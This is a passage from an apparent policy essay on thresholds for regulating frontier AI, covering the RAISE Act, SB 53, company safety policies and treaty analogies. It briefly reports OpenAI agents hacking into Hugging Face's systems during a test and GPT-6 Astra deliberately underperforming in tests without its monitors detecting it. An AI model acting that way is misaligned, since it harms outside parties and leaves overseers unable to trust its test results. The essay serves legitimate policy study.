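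The cost condition could have raised the effective threshold every year as chips got cheaper, even though better training methods were a reason to lower it. On Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures, a final training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before reaching $100 million. If the price of computation then halved, $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

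The other definition covered small models distilled from larger ones. Such a model counted as a frontier model if the larger model did and if the compute used to train the smaller one cost more than $5 million. At the 2024 prices, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the main threshold. The definition was a rare attempt in law to address one of the known gaps in compute thresholds.

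The clause did not cover an efficient model trained without a larger one, and an outsider would often struggle to prove that distillation had taken place. The law's duties also applied only to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A small company that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would therefore have made a frontier model without taking on any duties.

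Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's RAISE Act would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, and the legislature agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

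The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the cost condition and the distillation clause. Like SB 53, it counts the compute used for a developer's later changes to an existing model. This does not replace the distillation clause, because distilling a model usually means training a new one, and on the most natural reading only the new model's own compute counts.

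| Rule | Threshold for a model | Test for large developers | Distilled models | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | None | No special rule | Commerce Department |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | No special rule | Legislature, after yearly advice |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Covered above a compute cost of $5 million | Legislature |
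| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | No special rule | Legislature, after yearly advice from 2028 |

The change from spending to revenue matters most for well-funded companies with little revenue. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion and trains a model with 10^27 FLOP before it has any customers. Under the 2025 text, it would have been a large developer once its compute costs passed $100 million. Under the 2026 text, it would have only the basic duties and would not face civil penalties, which the state's attorney general can seek only against large developers. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

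A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and consider further reporting requirements. The office probably cannot change the threshold by rule, because the threshold is part of the statute's definition of a frontier model. The law also requires the office to recommend updates to the statute in its yearly reports, starting in 2028, which it would hardly need to do if it could change the definitions itself.

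The office could still influence which models the law covers, because the statute does not explain how to count operations or what makes a modification "material". Rules on these points could determine whether the law covers a model just below 10^26 operations, but they could not extend it to a model trained with 10^25.

### Agency, legislature or executive

An agency can usually revise a threshold fastest, because its staff can follow the evidence all year and don't have to wait for a legislature to take up the issue. SB 1047 would also have avoided a gap in the rules by keeping the old definition in force until the agency wrote a new one. The objection is that unelected officials would decide which companies have legal duties. Delegates in 1925 had a similar complaint about binding decisions by the League's Health Committee, although a state legislature can take back a power much more easily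 than treaty members can. Speed also depends on whether the agency chooses to act. The European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act but apparently has not done so.

Leaving the decision to elected legislators answers the objection about legitimacy, and companies can plan around a threshold that rarely changes, but updates are slow. SB 53 passed in September 2025 and took effect the following January. If legislators followed the same schedule after receiving the first report on 1 January 2027, a new threshold would apply from January 2028. If methods improve tenfold a year, the recommended threshold would by then be out of date by a factor of ten.

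Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary that largely supports SB 53, doubts whether the department will persuade the Legislature to keep updating the threshold. It cites training efficiency doubling every 16 months, which is growth by a factor of about 1.7 a year. That rate is old and well below the estimates for language models, which range from 3 to 10 a year, so the problem is more serious than the commentary suggests.

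Legislators can amend a law quickly when they have a reason to. The bill to amend the RAISE Act went from introduction to signature in under three months, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. But besides bargaining over the definition of a large developer, the legislature also reduced the penalties and deleted the distillation clause. Supporters of a strict law may therefore prefer to keep an outdated threshold rather than hold a vote that reopens the rest of the law. An agency that can change only the threshold avoids this risk.

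A federal bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would let the Secretary of Energy propose a replacement for its definition based on 10^26 operations. The original definition would stand unless Congress approved the new one by joint resolution. Members would at least have a specific proposal to vote on, whereas California's legislators have to turn a recommendation into a bill.

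A president or governor can act fastest. Biden set three thresholds by executive order, and Trump removed them the same way less than fifteen months later. Newsom's more recent order was similarly fast and weak. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported the order on 18 September 2026, and the recommendations came out exactly two months later. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists among them mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI systems that design their own successors.

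The governor's announcement calls for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, but it does not propose a new compute threshold. The existing threshold could become less important if legislators applied the standards to literally all AI companies. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised quick legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on independent auditing of AI companies, urged Newsom to use his existing powers or call a special session instead of waiting.

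All three arrangements have a poor record so far. The only American threshold that an agency could revise was revoked before the agency finished its first rule, and neither state legislature has yet changed the number of operations. The changes that legislators did make narrowed the laws. California, for example, raised its revenue test fivefold before passing SB 53. Export limits followed a similar pattern, because companies that wanted looser rules had the strongest reason to ask for changes. An agency could face the same pressure, but a duty to review the number each year and decide whether to change it would at least force the agency to explain why it had left the threshold alone.

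### Federal attempts to override the states

As of early December 2026, federal action had apparently not displaced either state law. In December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, threatening lawsuits against states over "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws (Davis Polk, *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump issued his. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

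Congress could override all three. A House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, reported in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

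The House draft would change less than its effect on the states suggests. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's definitions largely follow the state laws, although it applies a revenue test even to ordinary frontier developers. A start-up with a very large model and few customers might therefore have no duties. Even without a ban on state laws, a federal definition would influence California's threshold, because SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition where it can.

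## Thresholds based on what a model can do

California and New York decide which models to regulate by counting the operations used to train them. The companies that build those models have written safety policies in which duties begin once a model can do something dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies. A capability threshold still applies when training methods improve. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon meets the threshold whether training it took 10^24 FLOP or 10^27.

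The policies are voluntary, but lawmakers have borrowed from them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy institute GovAI, calls them a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI cover their legal duties in separate documents. One of these, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, notes that the company's voluntary policy, unlike the legal one, does not depend on compute thresholds.

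### Help with biological weapons in three policies

The table compares how three companies define roughly the same danger. It uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

| Company | Threshold | Duty once a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Maintain protections called ASL-3, including filters on dangerous requests and security against theft of the model |
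| OpenAI ("High") | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | Hold back release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Google DeepMind ("CBRN uplift level 1") | The model helps people with low to medium resources, "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | Before outside release, write a safety case and have an internal body accept the remaining risk |

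All three definitions depend on uplift, the difference a model makes to what someone could do without it. Google DeepMind compares the model with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the baseline in the past keeps the threshold from drifting. If companies compared each new model with slightly older ones that already gave much of the same help, no single release would seem to add much.

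None of the definitions specifies how much uplift is enough. Suppose 5 per cent of volunteers complete a difficult laboratory task with only the internet, and 20 per cent complete it with a model's help. The model has quadrupled the success rate but added only 15 percentage points. On an easier task, the rate might rise from 40 to 80 per cent, which only doubles it but adds 40 points. The definitions use words like "significantly" and "meaningful", so the company has to decide which of these results is worse. As recently as July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta et al., 2026) proposed a method for comparing measured uplift with a threshold.

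### How companies test for a threshold

Testers start by working out how someone might misuse the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes using published research, case studies and expert surveys for this, and calls the estimates of the resulting harm "highly uncertain". Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks or questions that resemble parts of the work. A capability threshold therefore also relies on a proxy for danger, the test score, but it is a much closer one than training compute.

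Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to flag a model that might cross the real threshold before the next full assessment. An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan. If the company decides the model is still far from the real threshold, it may respond only by moving the alert threshold. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and the threshold. Anthropic dropped that figure in October 2024 because its methods could not measure the buffer with confidence.

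Running some tests can be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A regulator can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, but no one could measure these agents' hacking ability until they had been built and had tried to hack something.

The effect of these thresholds depends heavily on how inconclusive tests are treated. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced stricter controls on an unreleased model called Astra because the company could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the higher of the company's two levels for hacking. If a regulator had needed to prove that Astra was dangerous before imposing controls, the company could have carried on as before with the same test results.

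### Tests that become too easy

OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model with a perfect score is at least as good as the test can measure, so the test can't show whether a later model is better. Astra's score may not even reflect skill, because OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data had included material from the test.

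The company built a replacement from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two unknown flaws. But 20 items give an imprecise result. A model that solves 18 of them could plausibly have a true success rate on flaws of this kind anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. Published accounts of these flaws will also end up in the training data of later models, so the replacement will probably not stay useful for long either.

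OpenAI also relied on expert-led assessments, in which Astra broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system. Experts can choose harder targets as models improve, so these assessments can stay useful longer than a fixed set of questions. But they are slower, and another team of experts might reach a different conclusion.

### Abilities that testers miss

A company tests a model with the tools available at the time. Users may later connect the model to better software or let it spend more computation on each answer, and it may then succeed at tasks it failed in the test. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by testing models with the software and extra computation that outsiders are likely to use. In October 2024 Anthropic set a six-month limit on how long such improvements could accumulate before it tested again.

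This form of ageing is hard to document. None of the three companies appears to have published a case from 2025 or 2026 in which it ran the same dangerous-capability test on the same model before and after better tools arrived. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as picking the best of several answers, though it thought it had probably not missed much.

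The assessment of Astra is a partial example. OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" on 7 August to a definite finding on 1 September, after further tests and expert work. The extra work produced a clearer and more worrying answer about the same model, but OpenAI did not say that better tools were the reason.

A model can also do badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the released version, could deliberately underperform in tests without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. It did this when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, and in ordinary tests it respected safety restrictions more reliably than its predecessor. Even so, a low score from such a model is weaker evidence than a low score from an older one, a problem that the doctors who tested methadone for addiction did not face.

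### Wording that proves vague

A definition can seem clear until a model comes close to meeting it. One of Anthropic's thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

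Anthropic's new policy, two weeks later, had no separate threshold for entry-level research. It focused on a higher threshold, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean twice the progress in AI's abilities or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic explained in April that it meant progress in AI's abilities.

The two readings differ greatly. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years of such progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily produce that gain, because research also needs chips and time.

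In July, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only made up for a decline in human researchers' contribution. For example, if they ran out of easy ideas and contributed half as much, AI could make up the whole difference without crossing it. Total progress would have halved without AI, but Anthropic wants to detect progress that feeds on itself and speeds up. This was the third wording in less than five months, and the company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

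Vague wording does not always favour the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from April 2025, said that the High threshold for hacking "sounds pretty vague" and that the Critical one sounded extremely high. A model can reach the Critical level by producing working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the definition does not say how many. The expert evidence OpenAI described for Astra came from one browser and one operating system. The company could have argued that two systems were not many, but it applied the stricter controls.

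### Which revisions follow the evidence

Companies change their thresholds much faster than governments do, but each company revises the same thresholds it must obey. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. Google DeepMind has issued four since May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis.

| Date | Change | Company's reason | Effect |
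|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic no longer treats a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards | At the level first chosen, this ability does not call for them | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops testing persuasion as a separate risk | Clearer criteria for abilities that could cause severe harm | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users is the greater danger | Looser |
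| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to pause | A company that paused alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace | Looser |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds lower thresholds for "significant" harm | Some serious risks appear below the existing thresholds | Stricter |
| May 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons | The new wording fits the danger better | Unclear |

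A looser rule is not necessarily worse, since the first version may have been too strict. It helps to ask whether the company's reason for the change concerns the danger itself, and whether a model was about to trigger the duty at the time.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision mostly follows evidence. The company had learned from a year of testing that a three-month schedule made its staff rush, and it published a list of its lapses, including one round of tests that finished three days late. The May 2025 change is harder to defend. Anthropic gave a reasonable argument about insiders but cited no new finding, and it made the change on 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 standard.

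OpenAI also dropped its persuasion category at a convenient time. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company's recent models had already reached the "medium" level, and under the old rules it could not release a model above medium. Persuasion may fit badly in a policy about sudden catastrophes, but OpenAI was not forced to drop the category, since Google DeepMind has kept a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory.

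### The end of Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. That commitment lasted until February 2026. The version of 24 February separated what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The two differ widely in places. For models that could help a well-funded team develop a new kind of biological weapon, the July version recommends protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones to a wider range of uses. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor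 that will soon have one has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If it stopped while others continued, it argues, it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

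The argument is serious, and governments with morphine ester factories faced the same problem in the 1920s. But it is about competition, and it is not evidence that the models are less dangerous than Anthropic had thought. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It seems to have relaxed the duty just as it was about to apply, since it dropped the promise two weeks after reporting that it could barely rule out one of its thresholds.

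Anthropic did add some duties at the same time. It now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models, so the sabotage reports, which AI R&D-4 would have required, are now routine. It also says it may still pause in cases not mentioned in the policy.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take competitors' releases into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind may judge that a release adds little risk if equally capable models are already available with weaker safeguards. Each decision seems sensible on its own, but if several companies reason this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

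Astra shows that even a voluntary threshold can delay a company's training and add to the computation it needs. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and its largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computation as the activity it monitors. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that the model had reached the Critical level. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. Other filters are supposed to catch the rest, and OpenAI itself decided that the combination was good enough.

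Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI says it wants the framework to cover more of the training process. The new version should be easier to judge than most revisions, because the Critical duty has now applied to a real model and anyone can compare the old requirements with the new ones.

### Who decides that a model is dangerous

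The drug treaties' test of similar abuse and similar ill-effects was based on what a drug did, so it could cover pethidine. A capability threshold is similarly based on what a model can do. Both kinds of definition can still work after a list or a number is out of date.

Evidence about what a drug does stays useful much longer than evidence about what an AI model can do. A study showing that a drug is addictive remains valid because the drug does not change. A hacking test may be useful for only a year or less, and a finding that a model is safe may not hold once users have better tools. An AI regulator that relied on capability thresholds would therefore need to keep paying for new tests, whereas the World Health Organization could usually decide on a drug once.

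The drug system also gave the decision to someone other than the manufacturer, whereas AI companies apply the test to their own models. At Google DeepMind, an internal body decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the newsletter analysis of its framework criticises this reliance on internal judgment. Twelve companies use their own definitions, so two of them could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions, as governments could under the Hague convention of 1912.

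Outsiders have begun to play a larger part. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of some risk reports. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the rules on conflicts of interest and publication. These reviewers can embarrass a company that misjudges a model, but neither arrangement appears to let them block a release. The European Commission has that kind of authority, but it relies heavily on providers for information about what their models can do.

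## Ways to keep a threshold current

Companies can rewrite their own capability thresholds in weeks, but governments must follow a procedure to change a legal one. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer both have procedures that work without a new round of ratification. The Convention's makes it fairly easy to list a new substance, while the Protocol's makes it easy to tighten the limit on one already listed.

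### A ban that is wider than its list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, lists chemicals in three schedules but also bans weapons made from unlisted chemicals. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide from the OPCW, the organisation that runs the convention, explains the rule behind this, the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless people make, store or use it for a purpose the convention permits, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is not on the schedules. A waterworks may keep it to disinfect drinking water, but an army that loads it into shells has a chemical weapon.

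The schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention only identify chemicals for verification, according to Article II as published by OPCW. A country that makes a Schedule 1 chemical, the most dangerous kind, has to declare the facility and admit inspectors. If chemists invent a new nerve agent, inspectors have no routine way to look for it until governments update the schedules, but using it as a weapon is already illegal. Under the 1925 drug convention, by contrast, a drug missing from the list was outside the treaty's controls altogether.

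The Novichok nerve agents tested this arrangement. Kelle (2022) recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the schedules stayed the same from 1997 until June 2020, although published accounts had long alleged that Soviet scientists had worked on agents more toxic than those in Schedule 1. Governments took up the matter only after someone used one against Sergey Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. A second exposure nearby that June killed one person.

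A full amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention fails if any state votes against it, and takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. Article XV provides a quicker way to change the schedules. After a state proposes a change, the organisation's Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. A favourable recommendation is adopted unless a state objects within another 90 days. If one does, the conference of all the parties decides. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General's notice.

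The table shows how long this took, using dates from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in Salisbury | 4 March 2018 | – |
| Proposal by Canada, the Netherlands and the United States | 16 October 2018 | 226 |
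| Executive Council recommends it | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Conference adopts it, after one state's objection | 27 November 2019 | 317 |
| Change binds all parties | 7 June 2020 | 193 |

Without the objection, the change could have applied from about October 2019, eight months earlier than it did. The conference adopted it by consensus, together with a separate Russian proposal. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirmed that no state had to ratify either one. The change was the first update to the list of banned substances, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* (2019).

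The three countries proposed class-wide control of two chemical families, covering versions with carbon chains of up to ten atoms at several places on the molecule. Their proposal gave one example from each family, and neither example had a known number in the standard chemical registry.

Even so, the families were too narrow to cover the Novichok agent used to poison the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in August 2020, two months after the change took effect. The OPCW reported that October that the substance resembled the newly listed families but was not on the schedules. The general purpose criterion still covered it. Kelle argues that the Novichok cases show the limits of lists and suggests that governments reaffirm the criterion.

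An AI law could divide the work in the same way. A general duty would apply to every model with dangerous abilities, and the compute threshold would only determine which models officials routinely examine. The EU AI Act comes close to this, since a model can have "high impact capabilities" below 10^25 FLOP. Purpose is a good test for nerve agents because hardly anyone makes one by accident, but most AI developers have a legitimate purpose and their models may still be dangerous. An AI law would have to be based on what the model can do, and officials would need tests that stay useful as models improve.

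### Tightening a limit without ratification

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. At first it required industrial countries to halve their production and use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, by about 1999. Article 2(9) lets the parties change such a limit through an "adjustment". If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The new limit normally binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice.

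Governments used this power quickly. In 1990 they replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

Adding a chemical is slower because Article 2(10) requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. For example, governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 to control hydrofluorocarbons, which manufacturers had adopted as substitutes for ozone-depleting gases but which warm the climate. The amendment came into force in January 2019, and the United States did not join until October 2022.

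The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is a more useful model for a compute threshold than the 1925 drug convention, which had no way to change a percentage. The European Commission's delegated act is similar to an adjustment because it would change the number for everyone without a new law. But Article 6 of the Protocol also requires governments to assess the limits at least every four years with advice from expert panels, and the AI Act sets no such timetable for its threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

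The ozone negotiators also had the advantage of broadly agreeing that CFC production should go down, and they argued mainly about how fast. AI regulators have not agreed whether a compute threshold should go up or down. An AI treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol would also be slow to add a new measure. If dangerous abilities came to depend mainly on inference, governments might have to amend the treaty before they could count inference compute.

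### Draft treaties with a compute cap

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, sets general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law instead of a compute threshold. Governments can adapt their measures to the severity and likelihood of harm. Better training methods won't make these duties obsolete, but governments have a lot of freedom to decide what the duties require, as they did under the Hague convention's clause on new derivatives.

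Researchers have drafted stricter treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a worldwide ban on developing AI systems using more than an agreed amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much more detailed plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead the agreement and at first be the only members of its Executive Council.

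| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

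The cap of 10^24 FLOP is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. Between 50 and 100 models were already above it in mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but the limit on further training would prevent major improvements. Scher and colleagues chose a low number partly to leave room for better training methods. They compare it with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so far below existing fleets that navies had to scrap dozens of large warships.

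The draft also limits unmonitored hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under favourable conditions they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

Scher and colleagues expect these thresholds to need changing. A technical body would test models trained within the limits to learn how much ability a given amount of compute now produces. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. All parties would meet every three years to review the whole agreement.

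The emergency power resembles the provisional control in the 1948 drug Protocol, but the veto makes it weaker. Suppose researchers discover a method that makes training three times as efficient, and the technical body cuts the cap from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If either government objects, the cap returns to 10^24 after a month, even though 10^24 FLOP now produces what used to take 3 × 10^24. The need for consensus protects the thresholds against pressure to relax them, as Scher and colleagues say, but it also makes an outdated cap harder to lower.

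### Banning the research that makes the cap obsolete

Scher and colleagues doubt that lowering the threshold would work for long. They assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, which is at the cautious end of the estimates. The largest group of chips that could safely go unmonitored would then shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and about two after two years. After three years, even a single H100 would need monitoring. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible.

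The draft would keep its threshold current by slowing AI progress. It restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or reduce the compute it needs, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. A technical division would sort this research into a controlled category, which governments would have to monitor, and a prohibited category, which they could not fund, publish or teach. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

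The drug conventions did not go this far. Even the 1931 presumption against new products restricted sales, not research.

To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. A much wider group, about 70,000 people, attends the main AI conferences.

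### Can anyone verify such a treaty?

Neither superpower would accept a cap without checking that the other was complying, so the proposal depends on inspection. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) found that most of the methods it examined would need years of research. Ansari reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. The tools a treaty most needs, such as tamper-resistant counters inside chips, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get them into enough chips.

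Physical access can replace some of this technology. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and slow the connections between machines so that people can run a finished model but not train a large new one. Scher and colleagues rely on such methods at first. Data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to find because of their size and power use, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. A group of fewer than 100 chips might be very difficult to find. At the rate they assume, 100 hidden H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about four months.

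Secret government projects are harder still. Barnett points out that a state may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes even if it has nothing to hide, and its rivals then cannot be sure that it is complying. A whistleblower might expose a violation, and the draft offers informants protection and asylum. But a government that feared its rival was close to superintelligence would probably want stronger evidence than the absence of whistleblowers.

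Part of the draft is already out of date. It allows people to keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of research at the leading companies, and OpenAI had found that Astra met its Critical threshold for hacking. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once such models exist, governments have to control their use as well as their training, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Barnett adds that restricting human researchers would achieve much less if AI could do the research.

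### The cost to research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defend it as the only way to stop better methods from making a limit on compute ineffective. They cite American nuclear secrecy as a precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. The courts have not settled whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could rule on it.

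Encryption is a more discouraging precedent. The United States treated it as a military technology until 1996, but programmers published strong encryption software and it spread around the world. AI methods are also easy to copy, and far more people understand them than understood atomic bomb design in 1946.

The boundary would also be hard to draw. A technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train might work just as well for a general-purpose one. Researchers who wanted to stay out of trouble would probably avoid even permitted work near the boundary, as chemists may do with drugs under class-wide control.

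Critics also worry about giving governments the power to track scientists and supervise computers. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestrained race is a greater threat to freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. The strength of this reply depends on how likely superintelligence is and how soon it might come. Someone who thinks a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is realistic may accept a research ban that would be absurd for almost any other technology, while people who think the danger is remote will mainly see the loss of useful science. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and suggest building up to it in stages.

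### Review on a fixed schedule

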